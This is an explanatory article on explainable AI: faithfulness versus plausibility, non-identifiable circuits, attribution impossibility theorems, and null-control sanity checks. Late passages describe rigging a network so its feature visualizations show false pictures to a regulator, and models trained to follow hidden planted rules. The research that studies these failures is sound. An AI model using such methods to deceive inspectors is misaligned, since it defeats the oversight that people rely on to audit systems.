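# When explanations of AI systems justify wrong answers, and what else can show that a system works

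## What an explanation can show about whether an answer is right

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most current systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through millions or billions of numerical steps that nobody can follow by reading them. Researchers therefore offer explanations, meaning anything meant to show why a model gave an output, from a coloured overlay on a photograph to a paragraph of reasons. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the wish for explanations to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s with a large explanation component. Often the person asking for an explanation cannot check the answer directly and hopes to rely on the reasons instead.

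*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that labelled a photograph of a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks irregular but is not cancer, as melanoma. The explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is the first item in the ABCDE rule, the checklist doctors teach the public for spotting melanoma, so the line would sound medical to a lay reader even though the diagnosis was wrong.

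GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, wrote that line, not the classifier. The researchers, who were studying how lay people and physicians use such advice, gave GPT-4V the photograph and the label and instructed it to explain the diagnosis, whether the label was right or wrong. GPT-4V did not contribute to the diagnosis. The line may even have been true of the photograph, since GPT-4V rarely invented visual signs in this study, but it was still a bad reason to call this mole a cancer.

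### Three claims

A reader could take the line about the two halves as support for any of three claims:

1. This answer is correct: the mole is a melanoma.
2. This is how the model reached it: the classifier compared the two halves of the mole.
3. The system solves the intended problem: it detects melanoma, and not something that merely accompanied melanoma in its training photographs.

In the mole example, the claim that the answer is correct is false. The claim about the classifier's method has no support, because GPT-4V received only the label and the picture. The example gives little evidence about whether the classifier solves the intended problem. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 85% on test images (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles), and a single explanation, good or bad, is weak evidence for or against that figure.

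These claims are easy to confuse because ordinary language uses "why" for all of them. In an example from Martens and colleagues, someone refused a loan might ask "Why did the system deny me credit?", which is about the model, or "Why am I not credit-worthy?", which is about their finances. The answers can differ because a model can predict default accurately from stand-ins that play no part in causing it. Chatbots make the confusion even easier. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that the supporting details in a chatbot's response describe why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it.

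### Plausible and faithful

The standard terms come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the people who read it. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have one property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing them is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge assumes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with any other kind of explanation.

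People can rate how plausible an explanation is by reading it, but not how faithful it is to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also expect that no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose information, and they ask for a measure of degree instead. There is still no such measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers assess faithfulness through indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the tests' conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

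Neither property determines whether the answer is right, so all four combinations of right or wrong answer with faithful or unfaithful explanation can occur. The melanoma label is a wrong answer with an unfaithful explanation. An answer is right but its explanation unfaithful if a bank's model refuses a loan to somebody who would have defaulted, and the explanation cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. Martens and colleagues use that phrase as their example of unfaithfulness, with an imagined model that ignores employment stability. A right answer with a faithful explanation is easiest to find in a very small model, such as a short decision tree that correctly flags a patient for high blood pressure, where the explanation is the branch that the patient's reading followed.

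The remaining case is a wrong answer with a faithful explanation, which Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge for language models in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Lipton (2018) gives a simple example in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. If the only orange objects in a set of training photographs are basketballs, a classifier may learn to label every orange object a basketball. It will then label a pumpkin "basketball", and the explanation "because it is orange" will be true of the model. The same explanation will be faithful when the classifier labels a real basketball correctly, even though the classifier still does not recognise basketballs. Readers will learn something from the explanation only if they notice that being orange is a bad reason for the answer.

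A real skin-cancer classifier had a similar problem. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in the European market on images with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles, causing more false alarms, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019). A heat map highlighting the ink on one of those moles would have been a faithful and useful explanation of a wrong answer.

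### Kinds of explanation

A heat map colours each part of an input according to its feature attribution, a score for how much that part contributed to the output. One common method calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would shift the output, and colours the pixels with the largest effect. Lipton warns that the result holds only for that exact input, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

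A simplified stand-in model imitates a complicated model for inputs close to a particular one. LIME, the best-known method of this type, feeds the original model many altered copies of the input, records the outputs and fits a small linear formula to them. The user reads the formula's weights as the explanation.

A second model may write out reasons for an answer, as GPT-4V did for the mole, or a language model may write reasons for its own answer. Lipton describes an early version in which one model played a game and another learned to describe the first model's strategy by imitating explanations from human players. That training favours text that resembles a human explanation, but it doesn't require the text to match how the first model plays.

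A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. The model generates each word from the words before it, so the trace can influence the answer, unlike a reason written afterwards. But the trace may leave out other things that influenced the answer.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. Researchers try to translate these lists into something a person can understand, for instance by finding a pattern in the numbers that appears whenever the input mentions a certain city. Although the numbers are part of the network's computation, the translation can be wrong.

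### Models that people can read directly

Heat maps, stand-in models and reasons written afterwards are post hoc explanations, which a separate step produces after the system has given its output. Martens and colleagues find it somewhat ironic to explain one complex system by adding a second, and they worry that this can create an illusion of understanding. The alternative is a model simple enough to read. Under Lipton's strictest test, a person must be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time, using the input and the model's parameters. A decision tree with a handful of branches passes this test and serves as its own explanation.

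Not every tree or linear formula passes, however. A very deep tree or a formula with thousands of terms would take too long for anyone to work through, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be easier to follow than either. Even a number that is easy to read can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, because people in those groups differ in both flu risk and vaccination rate. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which many language networks weight some words more than others. Several researchers had treated attention weights as a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

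When people can really read a model, they can tell how it reached its answer, but not whether the other two claims are true. For example, anybody can read the one-line model "If orange, then basketball", but it would label a pumpkin a basketball.

### When a convincing explanation is evidence

Suppose a reader has only the answer and an explanation that sounds convincing. How much more confident should that reader be? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

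P(right | convincing) = P(convincing | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(convincing | right) × P(right) + P(convincing | wrong) × P(wrong)]

P(convincing | wrong) is the share of wrong answers that come with convincing explanations. Suppose a system gives the right answer 80% of the time, and 90% of its right answers come with convincing explanations. Out of 100 answers, 80 are right, and 72 of those have a convincing explanation. How much a convincing explanation shows about whether an answer is right then depends on how many of the 20 wrong answers also have one.

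| Share of wrong answers with a convincing explanation | Wrong answers that convince, out of 20 | Chance the answer is right if the explanation convinces | Chance it is right if the explanation does not convince |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 18 | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 16 | 82% | 67% |
| 20% | 4 | 95% | 33% |

In the middle row, 88 explanations convince and 72 of them belong to right answers, so a convincing explanation raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to about 82%. In the bottom row only 76 convince, again with 72 right answers among them, and the probability rises to about 95%. Explanations of right answers convince equally often in every row. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between that rate and the rate for wrong answers, which is 90 to 80 in the middle row and 90 to 20 in the bottom row. When explanations nearly always convince, as in the middle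 row, one that fails to convince changes the probability more (a fall of 13 points) than one that succeeds (a gain of 2).

This is a reason to be suspicious of explanations that developers have tuned to please users. If the tuning pushes both rates towards 100%, users will like the explanations more, but the explanations will become worthless as evidence that an answer is right. The procedure for the mole carried some of this risk, because GPT-4V had to find reasons for whatever label it received. However, the researchers also told it to skip any criterion without visual evidence, so a wrong label could in principle have led to a shorter list of reasons.

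The ratio also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical vocabulary may convince a lay person of flawed reasoning that a doctor would spot. The same explanation can therefore be fair evidence for the doctor but almost none for the patient.

The formula does not include faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system whose heat map marks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These maps are unfaithful by design, yet a user who trusts only the answers with sensible-looking maps will do very well. Faithfulness does help indirectly, because fewer wrong answers will convince a reader who sees the model's real reason and can tell a good reason from a bad one. For example, a dermatologist who saw a heat map centred on surgical ink would discount the diagnosis.

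*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation computed from a model's input and prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has the full input and the prediction, and who knows all the relevant probabilities. Processing information the reasoner already has does not create new information about the world. Real people are not ideal reasoners, and an explanation may help them see something in an X-ray that they would have missed. Its value then lies in directing them to that evidence, which they must be able to assess. When Guo and colleagues applied their method to chest X-ray records, all four types of explanation they tried carried far less useful information on their own than the patient data did, though similar or contrasting cases did better than feature attributions.

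Whether a gain in probability matters depends on the decision. In Guo and colleagues' example, a physician is deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, and leaving the patient alone scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1. The biopsy is worthwhile only when the probability of disease exceeds that amount. If the threshold is 90% and the system's answer is "disease", an explanation that raises the physician's probability of disease from 80% to 82% doesn't change the decision, but one that raises it to 95% does.

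This reasoning works only if somebody knows the numbers. To measure how often explanations convince readers of wrong answers, researchers need readers like the system's future users and a set of cases whose right answers they have established by other means, such as a biopsy. The 80% in the example has to come from the same kind of test.

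## Why many different explanations can fit the same model

Suppose doctors inked every irregular mole in a collection of skin photographs and left the regular ones unmarked. A model labels the inked, irregular moles "melanoma" and the rest "harmless". Someone who sees only these photographs and labels could say the model uses the outline, uses the ink, or needs both. All three explanations fit every label, but they predict different labels for photographs outside the collection.

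| Photograph | In the collection? | If the model uses the outline | If it uses the ink | If it needs both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular, inked | yes | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma |
| Regular, no ink | yes | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Irregular, no ink | no | melanoma | harmless | harmless |
| Regular, inked | no | harmless | melanoma | harmless |

A fourth explanation, that either sign is enough, also fits. Another million photographs of the same two kinds would not help anyone choose among the four explanations, but one irregular mole without ink and one regular mole with ink would be enough to show which is right. Real inputs have many more than two features. If ten yes-or-no features always agree in the data, 1,022 of their 1,024 possible combinations are missing.

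Statisticians call an unknown quantity θ identifiable if different values of θ always produce different distributions of data, P_θ. In symbols, θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′. The mole model's rule is not identifiable from the collection, because four different rules produce the same labels.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon.) The paper treats an explanation as a statistical estimate: a simpler model, fitted to limited observations, whose job is to answer questions about the network. Its average error is

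L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer to q according to e)

where e is the explanation and D measures how far apart two answers are. The researcher has to choose which questions count, which forms of explanation to allow and how to measure error. After that, the explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed candidates has the lowest average error. It follows that identifiability depends on the questions as well as on the network. "What does the model output for the photographs in the collection?" leaves four candidates tied. Adding "What would it output for an irregular mole if someone removed the ink?" leaves two.

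### A stand-in model can hide the errors

An explanation that fits a model only approximately can also hide the model's errors. Suppose a hospital's model sorts 1,000 patients into "ill" and "healthy" and gets 950 right. An analyst fits a short, readable rule that matches the model's output for 950 of the patients. The 50 disagreements could be exactly the model's 50 errors. The rule would then be right about all 1,000 patients, and a doctor who studied it would find no sign of the model's errors, which are what the doctor most needs to know about.

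The rule could instead reach the same 95% agreement by copying all 50 errors and disagreeing with the model about 50 patients whom the model classified correctly. It would then be right about only 900 patients and would look worse to the doctor, but it would be a much better guide to the model's faults.

A stand-in can hide all of a model's errors if it disagrees with the model at least as often as the model is wrong. A stand-in that agrees with the model 95% of the time must reproduce at least three quarters of the errors if the model is wrong 20% of the time, but it may reproduce none if the model is wrong 1% of the time. The same agreement figure is therefore less reassuring for the more accurate model.

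*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. Explanations that cover only a limited range of inputs can be much simpler without losing accuracy there. People use stand-ins such as LIME in the hope of achieving this.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failures that researchers usually group together as fragility. One is estimation error, the variation caused by limited data or arbitrary settings. It affects circuits, the subsets of a network's parts that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how swapping the examples of a concept for equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) makes the related point that a circuit depends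 on the estimation procedure as well as the model. Yet researchers seldom publish circuits with any measure of uncertainty.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits the model badly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary feature attributions cannot capture some extremely simple functions that have a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Non-identifiability, the problem in the moles example, means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

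The remaining failure is to measure something other than what the explanation claims. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons, the individual computing units of a network, in a small language model that was choosing between two possible capitals for a country. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. This showed that the selected neurons mattered, but not that they stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France. When Yavuz replaced their values with values from questions about other countries, the preference barely changed, because the neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all the questions.

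More data and repeated runs reduce estimation error, or at least expose it, but they do not remove non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two sources of this problem. The first is underspecification, where the observations are compatible with several explanations, as in the mole collection. It mainly affects methods that predict outputs or concepts from data, and the paper's main remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example only simple ones. The second is overdetermination, where the network actually contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. It mainly affects methods that switch parts of a network on and off.

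The paper illustrates overdetermination with a tiny system. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. A researcher who switches B off sees that the output still equals X and concludes that only A matters. A colleague who switches A off concludes the same about B. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 rules out "only B", because the output becomes 1, which could not happen if only B mattered. The same test on B rules out "only A", leaving the explanation that includes both parts. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

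### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how many explanations can fit the same model by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inner layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They followed the two strategies of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithm inside a network.

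Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with its activations. They found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all. Researchers can instead start with an algorithm and look for neurons that respond as its steps would when values from one input replace those from another. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for this network, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

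Some of these explanations are closely related. In another of their XOR networks, "at least one input is on, and not both" passed the test, and so did "it is not the case that both or neither are on". The same neuron stood for "not both" in the first explanation and "both" in the second, which looks like little more than a change of label. But the explanations also differed in location, since either of two neurons could stand for "at least one".

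As the inner layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000. This is an undercount because the search skipped the densest circuits. None of the networks had exactly one such explanation, and even some untrained networks had several. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four tasks.

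Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may be unrepresentative. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They found one subnetwork that could do this, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each scored 100% with all other connections switched off. Chen and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that we should expect such pairs. The model's answer is roughly a sum of many small contributions, and with enough of them, very different subsets add up to nearly the same total.

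Different circuits may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

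In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found less agreement on the John-and-Mary task in the smallest GPT-2. Mahale varied the settings of the analysis, using only options from published software, and turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. Of the analyses, 7,561 produced a statement, and two of these statements drawn at random differed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers and the second most common to late layers. When circuit size was held fixed and left out of the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. The circuits also differed in function, so the statements were not just different descriptions of one mechanism. However, the circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size, so they carried some information.

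Mahale studied one model and one task, and Makou and colleagues drew mainly on one task, so it remains unclear which pattern is typical. The practical importance of interchangeable circuits also depends on the claim. They do no harm when somebody claims only that a model copies earlier words, but they are a serious problem when the claim in a filing is that early layers make the decision and a second analyst concludes that late layers do.

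### A theorem about feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a related result about scores for input features. It covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores φ_j of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output f(x) for this input and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, the baseline:

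Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use a different feature, each feature gets the same score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, have both properties.

The difficulty arises even in a model with one feature, such as a lender's model that uses only income. Suppose it gives an applicant who earns £30,000 a 60% chance of repaying, and its average prediction over the baseline is also 60%. Completeness then requires the score for income to be 60 − 60 = 0. Because the score depends only on the prediction at £30,000 and the baseline average, it would be zero whether the predicted chance rises, falls or stays flat around £30,000. An applicant who read the zero as "my income makes no difference" could be badly wrong.

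The general theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input in question, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are usually rich enough.

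Now suppose a user wants to tell two local behaviours apart, say "rising" and "falling", with a test that looks only at the attribution. Let Sens be the test's lowest chance of reporting "falling" across all the models that fall, and Spec its lowest chance of reporting "rising" across all the models that rise. Then

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both measures, and by the theorem, no such test can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. A model that rises locally and one that falls can therefore have the same score, and a test that uses only the score cannot tell them apart.

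This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also show that attributions can fail on more ordinary models. For a family of very simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature and which way to change the feature to raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

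The theorem does not rule out every way of learning about a model. If the model is linear, attributions recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient, the slope of the output at the input, is reliable for small enough changes. A user can also skip attributions and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 queries would be enough to check whether a model reacts to ten watermark pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that common post hoc explanations are uninformative under weak assumptions about the model, but that some become informative when its rate of change is limited. How much a user can learn from an explanation therefore depends on what the user already knows about the model.

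### What an approximate explanation must report

One reply is that nobody needs the single true explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities. An explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. There is also a philosophical defence of this view.

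*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this view but asks researchers to state the purpose, because the same explanation can serve one purpose and fail another. In the system with parts A and B, the explanation "A produces the behaviour" is adequate for an engineer who wants to make a smaller copy by leaving B out. It is useless to an engineer who wants to stop the behaviour, since switching A off changes nothing. Research papers often don't state the purpose. *Position* (Bordt et al., 2025), which also compares explainable machine learning to applied statistics, complains that papers scarcely discuss how explanations relate to the questions people have about the world.

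Which error to report depends on what the explanation is for. The 95% agreement is relevant to someone who wants to predict the hospital model's outputs, but someone looking for faults needs the agreement on the 50 patients the model got wrong, which could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Researchers must also report the uncertainty. If the readable rule reproduced 40 of the 50 errors, the observed rate would be 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. That range accounts only for chance in which patients the hospital saw, so the researcher has to list separately any rival explanations that fit equally well. For the mole collection, the researcher would list four explanations (outline, ink, both, or either) and the two photographs needed to tell them apart.

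## Testing explanation methods on models whose workings are known

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large network, so researchers can't check a proposed explanation against it. Instead, they build test cases in which they know the truth beforehand. They have run explanation methods on networks with random weights, rigged networks so that a standard display shows the wrong thing, and trained models to follow secret rules to see which methods help people discover them.

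### A dead salmon and a random network

A null control tests a method on a system that lacks what the method is meant to detect. The best-known example is the brain scan of a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed the fish 15 photographs of people and asked it to identify each person's emotion. They compared the signal at 8,064 points during the photographs and during rest, and 16 points differed significantly, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

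The threshold lets through about one in a thousand points where nothing is happening, so about eight should pass by chance alone. The analysis also blurs neighbouring points together, which makes these false positives cluster. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no points remained, even at a far looser threshold.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language network, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for components of its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some passed the usual 5% threshold. As with the salmon, these were false positives, and the same kind of correction removes them.

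The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on the random network did better than guessing. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help here, because the information really is in the activations. Even a random network takes in a word like "awful" as a distinctive list of numbers, and random layers don't erase the difference. It would be a mistake to conclude from the probes' success that the network has learned to work out sentiment.

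The remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks whose probe does at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

so 100 random networks allow a p-value as low as 0.01. On 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but not one layer differed significantly from the random networks. (The later layers did drift upwards, so this is not proof that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.) For parts of speech, only the middle layers stood out.

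A probe for the latitude and longitude of place names gave a more encouraging result. The researchers kept the embeddings, the learned numbers that represent words as they enter the network, and randomized everything after them. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%, while after the trained layers it was clearly higher. Training the layers had therefore added something, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

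### Heat maps of untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two null controls on heat maps. In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until nothing learned remained. In the second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorize its training images, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. If a heat map reflects what the original network learned, it should change in both cases.

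When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's layers, the maps from the plain gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, a coarser method that works from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced the same maps however many layers they randomized. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. The outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird", so someone judging by eye could easily accept such a map.

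Integrated Gradients, one of the attribution methods in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, gave a mixed result. Randomizing the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, but the shape of the bird remained visible because the method multiplies its scores by the input image. So whether the method passes depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) lists using unsigned scores among the complaints about these tests, and argues that a method can fail them for reasons other than ignoring the model.

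Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give one such reason. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. A map for an untrained network may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, and a correct map for the trained network will look much the same. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks where they knew which part of the image a correct map should highlight. They added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps for an untrained network highlighted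 both.

These results are compatible. Guided Backpropagation may give nearly the same map for a trained and an untrained network when an image has one central object, even though its maps do depend on the network when there are several objects. A failure is therefore evidence against using a method on the kind of image tested, not against every use of it. It is still a concern for anyone reading heat maps of moles, since a photograph of a single, centered mole is more like the lone digit than the espresso and the baboon.

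Passing such a test shows only that the saliency map depends in some way on the model's weights. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass the redesigned tests, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that such tests may be too weak for choosing between methods.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It approximates an activation x as

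x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a learned direction, or feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards a close approximation that uses few features, so nearly all the z values are zero for any one input.

There may be tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "terms related to measurements". A language model then uses the label to predict where else the feature is active. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's automatic interpretability score.

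In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. Scores fell to about chance in another control, where each word entered the network as fresh random noise every time it occurred, so the scoring method does not rate everything highly.

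The likely reason is similar to the one for probes. Text already has sparse structure, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve it. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" rightly gets a good score, because its label is accurate even in a random network, but it doesn't show anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues could tell the two kinds of network apart by measuring how many different words each feature responded to. Features in the trained networks responded to more words in later layers, while most features in the random networks still responded to only one or a few.

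Heap and colleagues' control shows that a high average score is not evidence of learned concepts, because a network that has learned none can also score highly. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features. They made artificial activations by adding together, on average, 20 of 3,200 known feature directions, then gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common,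 TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK, a closely related design, recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

Korznikov and colleagues also built partly random autoencoders for real language models. In the strongest version, each direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point throughout training. This version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on identifying topics from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). It also matched them on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). In that test, researchers replace features of "Paris" with features of "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

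This version is less random than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows an angle of up to 37 degrees. A direction can move that far and reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point, far more than expected by chance in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, although topic identification barely got worse. So some of the usual measures do detect learning. The researchers say they are criticizing evaluation methods, not rejecting sparse autoencoders, and suggest that new designs should have to beat these baselines.

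### Displays that show whatever the builder wants

Null controls reveal methods that find things that aren't there. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether somebody could make a method show something false. They studied feature visualization, which starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly alters it to make one unit of a network as active as possible. The final image is meant to show what that unit detects.

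Researchers took an image classifier with one unit for feathers and another for donuts, and built a new unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a donut when visualized. They did this by adding a small classifier that tells photographs from the synthetic images generated during visualization. The circuit passes on the feather signal and blocks the donut signal when the input is a photograph, and does the reverse when the input is synthetic. The two kinds of image look so different that the added classifier was right 99.5% of the time.

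Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to make every unit in a network's last layer display another unit's picture or, in one variation, the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another technique, they made all 512 units in a layer of a different network display nearly the same picture without changing its accuracy. The units they added were inactive for every natural image and active only at the extreme values that visualization produces.

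A company could in principle rig a network this way to mislead a regulator who inspects it through feature visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether that will ever be realistic, and a rigged network is weak evidence about networks that nobody has rigged. They therefore also examined an ordinary one. If a feature visualization for "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations it produced resembled those from cat photographs about as little as activations from photographs of unrelated things did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

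They also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing which image activates a unit most cannot guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image will activate it strongly or weakly. They recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. Passing their similarity check does not show that a method is trustworthy, and a method that withstands one attack may still fail against another.

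### Planted rules

Neither design shows whether an explanation method helps anybody predict what a model will do. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training rules into 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Each copy answered yes-or-no questions about cases described by ten fields: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film and whether a request to an AI system broke a policy. The right answer followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields, and the researchers kept only copies that followed their tree at least 95% of the time.

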